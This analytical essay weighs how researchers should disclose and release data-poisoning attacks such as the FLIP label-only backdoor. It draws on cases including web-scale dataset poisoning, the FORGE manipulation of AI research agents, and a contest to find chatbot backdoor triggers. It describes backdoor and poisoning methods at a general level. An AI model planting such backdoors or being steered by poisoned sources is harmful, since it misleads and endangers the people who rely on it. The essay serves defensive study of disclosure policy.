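An early, full description of FLIP sent to a labelling firm's general inbox could reach a dishonest employee with access to the finished labels before any customer had checked their data. Software researchers seldom face this problem to the same degree. A researcher disclosing the attack could avoid it by telling the firm which precautions to take and leaving out how the attack chooses labels. Random assignment and a log of edits are useful whichever labels an attacker wants to change.

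Sending the full method to a few large buyers carries less risk, because they have a strong reason to keep it quiet, and they need it to test their defences. But this favours big companies. A hospital that paid for 20,000 labelled scans probably wouldn't hear of the attack until publication day. A CERT could help by issuing a public advisory that day for people who don't read machine-learning papers.

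The notice should also cover old data. Installing a new version usually protects software users, but a backdoor stays in a trained model even if the labelling platform improves its checks. Recipients who change only how they buy future labels would leave their existing models unchanged.

### A disclosure that changed some datasets

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) did something close to this for a different kind of data poisoning. They studied datasets that are too large, or legally too awkward, to distribute as files. The maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. Some of the domain names lapse, and anybody can then buy them and serve different pictures from the same addresses.

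Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures, for $60. They bought six domains from each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the pictures, but returned only an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

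Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The user's software computes the fingerprint again after downloading and discards any picture that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this. The researchers also added the check, as an option, to the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had recorded.

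Their second attack was on Wikipedia, which many developers use as training text. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots and copies its articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can edit an article just before it is copied. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it. Carlini and colleagues made no edits. They estimated from public records that an attacker could get malicious changes into 6.5% of English articles. They told researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation and proposed copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while moderators reviewed it. For this attack, they report an acknowledgement from Wikimedia before publication but no completed fix.

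Checking hashes can exclude many harmless pictures. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded an older dataset again, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A user who kept only the matching pictures would have lost about two thirds of the dataset.

The warning also didn't reach everyone who needed it later. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes. Two older datasets already had hashes when the study began, but almost none of the download tools people had written for them checked the hashes.

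So coordinated disclosure can work for a weakness that no single company owns. It helped that there were only ten datasets to contact, that the fix was easy and mechanical, and that one tool handled most of the downloads. None of these advantages exist for labels that companies buy privately. There is no public list of the buyers, and auditors have to make judgements about doubtful pictures.

The fingerprints would be of limited use against a label-only backdoor. In the attack on expired domains, the attacker controls the pictures but not the captions, which is the opposite of FLIP. A fingerprint of the label file would reveal changes made after the maintainer published it, but not wrong labels from an annotator, because the maintainer would have computed the fingerprint from a file that was already corrupt.

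### Flaws in cryptographic designs

Cryptographers also have to disclose flaws that nobody can patch. If the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, every correct implementation of it is weak too, and the remedy is to stop using the method. Two cases from 2026 show different ways of handling such a disclosure.

The first concerned HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A team that included researchers in the Netherlands designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026), and it was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, which the company's researchers had found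 using one of its AI models.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to partners in the US government and industry, and timed its own article to coincide with an announcement on NIST's public mailing list. The designers therefore had between four and eight weeks' notice. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they helped verify the result, and that two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) notes that the designers had withdrawn HAWK from the competition by 3 August.

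This went smoothly because HAWK had known designers and a public process for judging it, and because the attack affected no system in use. Publishing the details put nobody's messages at risk. The closest equivalent for labels would be an attack on a proposed defence that no company had adopted. A few weeks' notice would be plenty for the defence's inventors to withdraw or repair it.

The second case involved cryptography that people rely on now. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They had reported these promptly to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". The companies do not name any algorithm in the statement, and they are withholding their methods and even the exact dates of discovery. They have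 also restricted access to the findings.

They could say so little and still give useful advice because a replacement already exists. NIST has published newer standards that use different mathematics and aren't affected by the weaknesses. A bank can switch to those standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

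The secrecy makes the danger hard to judge from outside. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two official notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

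A researcher with a new attack on labels could follow part of this approach by publishing only a warning at first. Owners don't need to know how the attack works to start auditing labels or keeping individual votes. But the defences against label-only backdoors are much less complete than a new encryption standard. An owner who had only a warning about FLIP could easily have chosen a defence that does little against it. Owners would also take a vague warning from a university group less seriously than one from two large companies and a government, and many might ignore it.

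Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and the companies acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Withholding the method gives people time to switch standards. Owners of labelled data have no alternative to switch to, so withholding an attack on labels would help only if they used the time to check their data.

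Cryptographers have begun to organise help with such decisions. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) describes the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which will advise researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects. By the end of November, it had published its membership and purpose but not its first statement. A similar group for data poisoning could give a second opinion to a doctoral student working alone on a question that two of the richest AI companies took to the government.

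### Where a report could go now

For now, a researcher would mostly have to use the channels that companies set up for ordinary software flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

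Only 8% of companies that provide large models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of providers of data science and machine-learning platforms. The second figure is discouraging for research on labels, because a customer may well train a classifier on such a platform. A firm that mainly sells human labelling might not count as an AI vendor under Piao and colleagues' definition.

Six policies list data poisoning as in scope and one excludes it, but vendors might still reject a report about a general attack. Eight vendors exclude some AI problems because nobody has shown enough impact, and others because the problem can't be reproduced reliably or patched. The inventor of a label-only backdoor can show that it works on CIFAR-10, but showing that it works on a company's product would require corrupting labels that the company is paying for, which would be an attack.

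Vendors have also been slow to act on reports they received. Piao and colleagues cite a team that told several companies about a single trick that worked against their commercial language software. The companies responded little, and most had not fixed the problem by the time the team published.

For some attacks on labels, it is clear whom to tell. If users can poison a chatbot by rating its answers, as Hillel and colleagues argue, the company that runs the chatbot should be told, because it decides how much those ratings count. It could limit the influence of any one account, or stop training on ratings while it investigates. The ordinary disclosure procedure works reasonably well here if the company has a channel for such reports and accepts them.

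Piao and colleagues mention earlier proposals for a standard report format, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. Relaying reports would be particularly useful for problems with labels. A company may sell a product built on another firm's model, trained on labels bought from a third firm, and not know where to send a report. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's provider or disclose whose model they use, so that researchers can contact the provider. Model providers could follow the same rule for their label suppliers.

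Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals concern jailbreaks, which get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. They want developers to accept reports all year and publish their criteria for judging severity. Their larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would assess each report, notify all affected developers and the relevant parts of government at the same time under a limited embargo, and help the researcher publish afterwards. They have some personal stake in this, since Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper once reported a jailbreak to a developer and received only an automated reply.

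A clearinghouse for label attacks would let a researcher send one report instead of guessing at dozens of recipients, but it would still have to find those recipients. A jailbreak affects a handful of well-known large developers, whereas a label-only backdoor could affect any organisation that buys labels. The clearinghouse would probably need a mailing list that buyers could join, and it would have to vet them, since an attacker would want to join too.

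Barton-Cooper and Gleave's warning about non-disclosure agreements applies even more strongly to attacks through labels. Some developers pay for reports only if the researcher agrees in writing not to reveal the finding without the company's consent, even after a fix. Such an agreement keeps information from the public even when a flaw affects only one company, but when the flaw affects everyone who trains on bought labels, the researcher may also have sold the right to warn the others. They want these agreements to allow reports to other affected developers and to governments. An author with a label-only backdoor should refuse to sign an agreement that doesn't allow such reports.

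In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it early-stage, and it depends on developers choosing to take part. It may still be the best place to report a weakness in training itself first, because CERT/CC is used to handling flaws that many companies share.

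### Whether publication counts as responsible disclosure

Some researchers regard the paper itself as the disclosure. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes short phrases that make certain language models lose information they have just processed. In the ethics section, the researchers defend "responsible disclosure through peer-reviewed publication, rather than obscurity". They argue that developers can't design around a weakness without knowing about it, and that a determined attacker might discover it anyway.

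A published paper reaches people whom no private message would, which matters a great deal when a flaw has no owner. Peer review also makes a report more credible. A labelling firm cannot easily tell a sound attack from an exaggerated one, and may take a report more seriously once independent experts have examined it.

Peer review doesn't give the people at risk any time to prepare. The reviewers are usually other researchers, and they have to keep the manuscript confidential. Lent and colleagues describe a case in which a reviewer works for a company and reads an anonymous paper about a severe flaw in that company's software. Telling the employer would protect users but violate the authors' rights, and saying nothing would leave the users exposed. The paper's authors could have avoided this dilemma by contacting the company themselves. Many researchers also post their attack papers as preprints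 before review, which makes the attacks public before the reviewers have finished.

A researcher can warn the affected parties in private and publish everything three months later, an option Le Mercier and colleagues also leave out when they contrast publication with obscurity. They do seem to recognise it, since they ask anyone who finds further weaknesses with their tools to "follow coordinated disclosure practices". Two of the models they attacked come from AI21 Labs and Nvidia. They could have told both companies before publishing, but they don't say in their ethics section whether they did.

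Lent and colleagues classify a paper in an open-access venue as public disclosure, which is the more accurate term. Public disclosure can be responsible when there is nobody to coordinate with, but the author has to justify it for the particular flaw, and passing peer review isn't enough. For a label-only backdoor, the case for publishing without waiting for a patch is fairly strong, because no patch will come. The case for publishing without first warning platforms and buyers is much weaker, since they could use the time before publication.

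An author could combine the two with little delay by sending the warnings on the day they submit the paper to a conference or journal, since review often takes about as long as a normal embargo. The author would have to hold back the preprint until the embargo ended. They should also say in the paper who received the warning and what they did, as Lent and colleagues recommend. If nobody replied, publication would not have been delayed, and other researchers would learn which companies don't answer.

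## Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

Le Mercier and colleagues' reasons for publishing their attack are the first two premises of an argument that security researchers have long made about software:

1. Attackers would find the method anyway.
2. Defenders cannot prepare for an attack they don't know about.
3. Publication leads researchers to build defences.
4. The people at risk use those defences.
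5. Therefore, publication lowers the expected harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, agree that disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, but they warn AI researchers not to assume the same of their own work. In their framework, the balance depends on what attackers already know or would soon discover, whether attackers could apply a published method, whether defenders can turn the knowledge into a solution, and how quickly that solution spreads. A browser vendor can usually fix a flaw with one patch and distribute it quickly, whereas corrupted labels are harder to fix and a solution would spread more slowly.

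### "Attackers would find it anyway"

Software companies keep records of who reported each flaw, so researchers can measure how often two people find the same one independently. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that a second party had reported 12.7% of them. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues used longer records from the browsers Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Google Chrome).

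| Software | Share of flaws found more than once | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% | Herr and colleagues |
| Firefox | 14.0% | Herr and colleagues |
| Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% | Herr and colleagues |
| Chromium, stable versions | 8.6% | Atefi and colleagues |
| Chromium, development versions | 4.3% | Atefi and colleagues |
| Firefox, stable versions | 9.3% | Atefi and colleagues |
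| Firefox, development versions | 12.4% | Atefi and colleagues |

Software flaws that somebody keeps secret seem to take longer for others to discover. CyberScoop reported on a study by the think tank RAND of a stockpile of flaws unknown to the software's makers. Other people had discovered 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

On these figures, it was an exaggeration to say that others would find most software flaws "anyway", at least within the length of an ordinary embargo. But nobody can rediscover a flaw once it is fixed, which keeps the browser figures down. Chromium's developers took 12 days on average to fix flaws in development versions and 81 days in stable ones. That may partly explain why the stable versions had twice the rate of rediscovery, although they also had more than six times as many outside reporters. Nobody will ever fix supervised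 learning in this way, so people can go on rediscovering an attack on labels indefinitely. RAND's 14-year figure may be a better guide to such attacks than the 90-day one.

All of these rates come from before AI models became good at finding bugs. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer who works with the Linux kernel's security list, as saying that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau says that two people now report the same bug every day, which "never happened before". The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according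 to Tom's Hardware. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimates that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are now reported more than once.

AI models don't always succeed at rediscovery, though. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models available that spring on six bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, giving each model three attempts at each bug. GPT-5.5 found the assigned bug in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. But GPT-5.5's attempts cost $61 in total, or about $12 per success, so anyone could afford many more. Models have also improved since.

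These rates are hard to transfer to attacks on labels. A bug sits in a particular piece of code, so two people who run the same tool on that code will often find it. Designing FLIP involved many choices that another team could have made differently, as Rong and colleagues did in their much weaker attack.

Another objection is that these records mostly cover people who report flaws, and dishonest annotators don't publish what they find. Atefi and colleagues found significant differences between the kinds of flaws that outside researchers report and the kinds that attackers exploit, so a high rate of rediscovery among researchers doesn't show that attackers will soon find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues mention one small piece of evidence about attackers. When a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, somebody else had already found and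 used one of five serious flaws in the leak. They advise scepticism about this 20% rate because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stockpile leaked.

Even an attacker who would never invent FLIP may not benefit from reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use a publication but not skilled enough to do without it. An intelligence service that wanted a label-only backdoor could probably have developed one without the 2023 paper, and an annotator with no programming experience could do little with it. The people in between include engineers at labelling firms who know how to train models and can edit finished label files. There are probably few such people, but they have the access that FLIP needs.

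AI can both shrink and enlarge this zone. Better models make it easier for anyone to rediscover an attack, so publishing it adds less. They also make the attack easier to apply. Bagnall warns that language models help people build a working exploit from only a patch or an announcement. Such a model could probably also turn the description of a method into a program, which would bring less skilled annotators into the zone. It is an open question which effect is larger for attacks on labels, and the evidence from software covers only easier rediscovery.

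Attackers also might not use the method even if they had it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that people who attack deployed machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, not the algorithms in research papers. Recent figures for ordinary software are consistent with this. The security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. CyberScoop reports that the rate for all flaws was about the same. Most known flaws go unused, presumably because attackers need only a few that work.

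Evidence that attackers would not bother with an attack makes harm from publishing it less likely, but it weakens the case for benefit just as much, because a defence against an attack that nobody attempts protects nobody. Supporters of publication sometimes cite this evidence to show that publishing is harmless. In doing so they replace the premise that attackers would find the attack anyway instead of supporting it, and the two claims can't both be the reason to publish.

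### "Defenders cannot prepare for what they do not know"

An owner can check labels without having heard of FLIP. Ordinary annotation errors already make a model less accurate, so owners always had a reason to collect second opinions, keep every worker's answers and search for labels that don't fit their pictures. Certified training even offers some protection against attacks that nobody has invented yet, and the first such methods appeared three years before FLIP. One could argue, then, that owners needed only a general warning about labels.

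The reply is that, without a real attack, owners had good reason to believe, wrongly, that distillation would remove backdoors, because researchers had recommended it for this. Nobody would have learned from a general warning that, of the three defences Jha and colleagues tried, only SPECTRE was worth using.

Details of the attack also helped later researchers understand why defences fail. Jha and colleagues had shown that the model's internal representations of the mislabelled pictures gradually move into the attacker's chosen class during training. Dey and Islam cite this as direct evidence of the weakness that their audit avoids. A warning that "labels can carry backdoors", without further detail, would not have pointed them to that weakness.

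The premise therefore holds better for researchers than for owners. Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether each side can understand and use what it reads, and few buyers of labels employ anyone who could use FLIP to write a safer purchasing policy. A hospital with 20,000 labelled scans needs a program that lists suspicious labels, and evidence that the program works on scans. Until someone supplies both, the hospital has learned little except that it is exposed, while an attacker in the Goldilocks zone can start work on the day of publication.

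That gap is usually smaller in software, because the vendor is best able to understand the flaw and can also fix it. With labels, knowledge of the flaw has to pass from academic researchers to toolmakers, then to platforms and owners, and no one is responsible for passing it on.

### "Publication leads to defences"

FLIP's clearest contribution to defence is the audit that Dey and Islam published in October 2026. They attacked four pairs of classes. For trucks and deer, they used the corrupted labels that Jha and colleagues had released. The other three pairs had no released labels, so Dey and Islam generated new ones with the same procedure.

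Those extra pairs were the ones where the audit only partly worked. If Dey and Islam had been able to test only trucks and deer, they might have reported that the audit worked fully. Owners are better off knowing that the defence is partial, and they know this because the attack was available to people who wanted to stop it.

Publication also let Dey and Islam test what happens when attacker and defender know each other's methods. They gave an adaptive attacker the audit's scoring program, and, as expected, most of the wrong labels then got past the audit. But this weakened the attack, because the labels that look innocent are mostly not the ones that plant a strong backdoor. After an audit, the attack on dogs and cats succeeded between 14% and 24% of the time, and leaving the audit out raised this by only four or five percentage points. An attacker who faced no defence and made no effort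 to hide had succeeded 94.7% of the time. The audit therefore protected the model mainly by limiting what the attacker could try. Dey and Islam caution that an attacker who redesigned the whole attack around the audit might do better.

However, the audit came three years after FLIP appeared in 2023, and Xu and colleagues published a stronger attack in the meantime. SPECTRE was available from the start, but its drawbacks and limits became clear only when Dey and Islam tested it. If the audit counts as a benefit of publication, the attacks that built on FLIP or used it as a baseline should count against publication.

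The wider field may have the same problem. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) examined the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 papers that mainly contributed an attack and 518 that mainly contributed a defence, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Security conferences and journals had a ratio of 2.1 to 1, while those devoted to AI were nearly balanced. In a second sample of survey papers, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1.

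Zhang suggests several causes. An attack paper only has to show that one system fails under some conditions, but readers expect a defence to work across many models and datasets and against attackers who adapt. A later attack can also make a defence paper obsolete, while the discovery of a weakness still counts as a contribution. Finally, a university group can demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, but securing a product takes engineers who maintain it for years.

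The count can't show how often an attack paper leads to a defence, and it depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences. One review, of attacks on models whose inner workings are hidden, accounts for 172 of those attacks and 5 of the defences. Without it, the totals are 615 and 558, which is close to even. Another review, of certified defences, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Leaving out that one instead gives 768 and 401, or nearly two to one. Someone could choose 16 reasonable reviews and get almost any ratio in that range. None of the 16 is mainly about poisoning or backdoors, so the figures are weak evidence about labels in particular.

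Zhang also considers that the imbalance may be healthy. A young field may need to map its threats before it can defend against them, and companies have little reason to publish the defences they use. Zhang finds the first explanation less convincing for areas that researchers have studied for years, since the gap widened as the field grew. Label-only backdoors are still fairly new, though, and this explanation best justifies attack papers that correct a mistaken belief, as FLIP did. It would be a weaker justification for another paper that only made a backdoor slightly stronger.

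Counting papers also gives every defence equal weight. A label-only backdoor needs wrong labels, so a good enough check of labels would work against FLIP, its successors and careless labelling. That one defence could outweigh the harm from a dozen attack papers. It is not yet known whether Dey and Islam's audit is good enough, because they tested it only on wrong labels made by FLIP's procedure.

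### "The people at risk use those defences"

A defence reduces harm only after the owners of labelled data adopt it. No study measures how many of them changed anything after FLIP appeared. The nearest evidence again comes from software, where economists have tracked what attackers do after a disclosure.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, begin with a model of the attackers' decision. The number of attacks on a flaw is

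N × m × κ × F,

where *N* is the number of potential attackers, *m* is the share of them who know about the flaw, *κ* is the number of attacks each can launch, and *F* is the share for whom attacking is worth the cost of getting started. An attacker's expected gain is

κ × (ρn(1 − θ) − c).

Here *n* is the share of computers with the flaw, *θ* is the share of those computers that users have protected, *ρ* is the value of a successful attack and *c* is the cost of each attempt. Publication raises *m* immediately, because more attackers learn of the flaw. It also raises *θ*, but only as fast as users protect themselves. As *θ* rises, the expected gain falls and fewer attackers find the effort worthwhile. The model doesn't determine which effect is stronger, so Arora and colleagues examined data.

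Between November 2002 and December 2003, one study used 14 honeypots, computers connected to the internet only to attract and record attacks, and matched the recorded traffic to 328 known flaws. Attacks on secret flaws increased slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. Attacks also dropped when a patch came out for a flaw that was already public. But when the patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, probably because attackers learned from the patch before users had installed it.

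Ransbotham and Mitra compared the two kinds of disclosure using far more data, 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. In an LSE Business Review article about their 2015 study, they report that attacks began sooner when researchers told everyone at once than when they told the vendor first. The attacks also ended sooner, and their total volume was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that immediate publication makes defenders act faster too, since attackers move on when a method stops working. They don't conclude that either policy is better.

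Both studies give some support to publication, but in a setting where vendors can issue patches. In Arora and colleagues' terms, *θ* can rise within weeks when a vendor sends out an update. For labels, *θ* rises one owner at a time, as each decides to audit a dataset and retrain a model. Attacks would then start early, as they do in software, but might not end early. Carlini and colleagues offered a simple fix for web-scale datasets, and even that was adopted by only six of ten maintainers.

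In the same model, *κ* is large for software because one person with an exploit can attack thousands of computers in an afternoon. It is small for annotation because a dishonest annotator has to get work on each dataset he attacks. Even a large rise in the number of people who know the method would therefore produce few additional attacks.

Arora and colleagues note that the honeypots can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation or attacks by its own employees. This limitation matters more here than it did in 2006, because those are the most likely forms of label corruption. The findings therefore describe the behaviour of a rather different kind of attacker.

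Some critics doubt that fixing individual flaws achieves much even in software. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for evidence that finding and patching flaws had improved programs, and could not confirm a substantial improvement. People might keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for a long time. If the supply is practically endless, fixing one flaw leaves attackers with plenty of others, and announcing it lets them exploit it until it is fixed. The same could be true of attacks on labels. For example, an owner who stops FLIP still faces the attack by Xu and colleagues. The best answer is that owners should adopt defences against wrong labels in general, not a filter for each published attack, but this works only if such defences turn out to be strong enough.

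A repair may also stop one exploit but leave another working. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI systems attack and repair software, including programs whose flaws were not public. In 92 of 524 tests where a defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked. Similarly, an owner who tests a label audit only against FLIP could miss other attacks that still work. Better AI doesn't reliably favour defenders either. On 209 publicly known flaws, an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs, while one system built on GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs.

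Publishing a software flaw puts pressure on the vendor to fix it, but publishing an attack on data labels creates almost no such pressure. Arora and colleagues cite earlier research in which early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, and another study in which firms lost market value after flaws became public. No labelling firm had to answer for FLIP, and customers could not tell from the paper whether one supplier was better or worse than the others.

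### A comparison with invented numbers

The premises can all be partly true, so whether publication lowers harm depends on how their effects add up. Suppose that 10,000 companies train models on labels they have bought. Each has a probability *p* of facing an attempt to plant a backdoor in a given year, defences stop a share *d* of the attempts, and an attempt that gets through costs *L*. The expected yearly loss for all of them together is

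10,000 × p × (1 − d) × L.

Every number in the table is invented, with *L* set at $1 million.

| Invented scenario | Chance of an attempt per company | Share of attempts stopped | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes the attack | 0.10% | 10% | $9.0 million |
| Published, and defences spread well | 0.15% | 50% | $7.5 million |
| Published, and defences spread poorly | 0.15% | 30% | $10.5 million |
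| Published, defences spread well, but attempts double | 0.20% | 50% | $10.0 million |

In the second row, publication makes attempts half as common again and still lowers the loss by $1.5 million. In the third row, fewer companies adopt a defence, and publication raises the loss by the same amount. The verdict changes when the share of attempts stopped falls below 40%. In general, publication lowers the loss only if the chance of an attempt grows by a smaller factor than the chance that an attempt gets through shrinks:

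p₁ / p₀ < (1 − d₀) / (1 − d₁),

where 0 marks the value without publication and 1 the value with it.

The loss per attack doesn't appear in this condition. If each attack cost $10 million instead of $1 million, every row's total would be ten times larger, so a wrong decision would cost more, but the rows would keep the same order and the right decision wouldn't change. The loss does matter if publication changes it. If owners who had read about the attack recognised it earlier and lost only $800,000 each time, the third row's total would fall to $8.4 million, and publishing would again be the better choice.

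If a defence is only partly effective, publication can easily bring no net benefit. Suppose 10% of companies were fully protected before publication and another 40% then adopt an audit that stops three quarters of attacks, roughly what Dey and Islam achieved on their harder pairs. Together these defences stop 40% of attempts (10% plus 30%). The expected loss is then $9 million with or without publication, even though half of the companies now defend themselves.

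The effect of publication also depends on how soon a defence follows. Suppose attempts rise to 0.15% as soon as the paper appears, but a practical defence takes three years to arrive, after which defences stop half of all attempts. For the first three years the loss is $13.5 million a year, which is $4.5 million more than if nobody had published. From the fourth year it is $1.5 million less, so it takes nine more years to make up for the first three. This scenario is too pessimistic for FLIP on trucks and deer, because SPECTRE was available at once, but it is more plausible for dogs and cats.

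That calculation assumes the attack would otherwise have stayed secret. If another team were going to publish it a year later, holding back would only delay the three bad years by a year. It would save $4.5 million in the first year and lose $6 million in the fourth, when defences would have arrived if the paper had come out earlier, so publishing at once would be better by $1.5 million. This is the most favourable reading of "attackers would find it anyway", and it depends on other researchers publishing the attack, not on attackers finding it.

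An author deciding whether to publish can at least roughly estimate most of these quantities. Experiments show how much of the attack a defence stops, and the access an attack requires gives a rough idea of how many people could attempt it. The share of owners who will adopt a defence is the hardest to estimate, and it is also what reverses the verdict between the second and third rows. For software, an author can look up how quickly users installed earlier patches, but nobody has collected equivalent figures for audits of training labels.

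The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. A company that never adopts a defence faces a 0.15% chance of an attempt instead of 0.10%, so its expected loss rises by half even in the scenario where publication does the most good. Ransbotham and Mitra raise the same concern about disclosure in general, that it may do more harm to weaker, poorer or less sophisticated groups. Among buyers of labels, those groups would mostly be small organisations that have nobody to read the paper or run the audit.

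## How much of an attack to release

Researchers who publish an attack can still withhold parts of it. Jha and colleagues released nearly everything about FLIP, including the finding that wrong labels alone can plant a backdoor, the idea behind the attack, the full procedure, code, and sets of corrupted labels. They could have stopped at any of these, and the choice would have affected attackers and defenders differently.

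### What each part is worth to whom

The table compares three readers. The skilled attacker, such as an engineer at a labelling firm, can train models and write programs. The unskilled annotator can do neither. The defender is an owner of labelled data or a researcher who tests defences.

| Part of the release | Skilled attacker | Unskilled annotator | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness exists | A reason to look for a method | Almost nothing | A reason to check labels |
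| The idea | A shorter search | Almost nothing | A hint about which defences may fail |
| The full method | A working attack, after some programming | Instructions to give to an AI agent | An attack to rebuild and test against |
| Code | Saved time | A working attack, if someone adapts it | A faithful attack for testing any defence |
| Corrupted labels | Little, unless the target uses the same pictures | Little, for the same reason | A test that is ready to use and the same for everyone |
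| Poisoned models | Little | Little | Practice at finding backdoors |

The idea was very useful to a skilled attacker because many of the components already existed. Jha and colleagues adapted a technique other researchers had developed for shrinking datasets and based their code on an earlier toolkit for backdoor experiments.

The code that Jha and colleagues released includes a program that trains a victim model and measures whether the backdoor works. An inexperienced attacker might value this program as much as the attack itself, because without it he couldn't tell whether his attack had worked.

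Which part of an attack is most dangerous to release depends on the attack. FLIP's finished labels are less dangerous than its code because they apply only to public datasets. In another attack, the finished material may be the most dangerous part if an attacker can use it unchanged.

### Holding back the finished material

In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked AI research agents, which search the web over several rounds and write a report. The attacker plants a few false documents that support one another. With five of these documents in the search results, an average of 26.4% of each report matched the false story, weighted towards claims that shape how a reader understands the topic.

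Pan and colleagues withheld their attack documents, the scripts for making them and any tools for getting them onto the live web. They released code for measuring the damage, summary results, simplified versions of their prompts and a defence that keeps reminding the agent of the user's original question. On ten test questions, this defence cut the measured damage from 38.5% to 18.3%, while the best of three other defences cut it to 23.9%. They say an attacker who planned around their defence could still get documents past it.

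Publishing the procedure but withholding the finished false documents was sensible, because anyone could have posted the documents. But withholding them probably did little to hinder a skilled attacker. In the procedure, a person chooses the false story, a language model drafts the documents, and a person checks them. An attacker who wanted to spread a different story would have had to write new documents anyway.

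The restriction hinders other defenders more. A researcher with a new defence has to write their own false documents to test it. If the damage falls to 15%, the defence may be better than the one in the paper, or the documents may be less convincing than the originals.

Pan and colleagues explain what they withheld and why in an ethics section after the conclusion. In the abstract, they write only that code is available, so a reader who stops there could easily expect the code to include the whole attack.

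An author who applied this policy to a label attack would withhold the wrong thing. FLIP's finished labels are fairly harmless and very useful for testing, while an attacker would want the program that makes new ones.

### Releasing poisoned models

Researchers can also release a model that already has a backdoor and ask others to find it. Rando and Tramèr released the main poisoned models from their study of dishonest chatbot annotators, along with their code, to encourage research on this kind of backdoor.

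*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that followed in 2024. The organisers trained five chatbots, each with a different secret trigger, and offered $7,000 in prizes for finding text that made the chatbots behave as harmfully as possible. Entrants received the chatbots, 42,000 training examples and a program that scored how harmful an answer was. The organisers kept the triggers and 2,300 test questions secret until they had judged the 12 valid entries.

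The best entry produced about 91% of the real triggers' combined effect. Another team found one trigger exactly and all but the last character of a second. Five entries produced less than a quarter of that effect.

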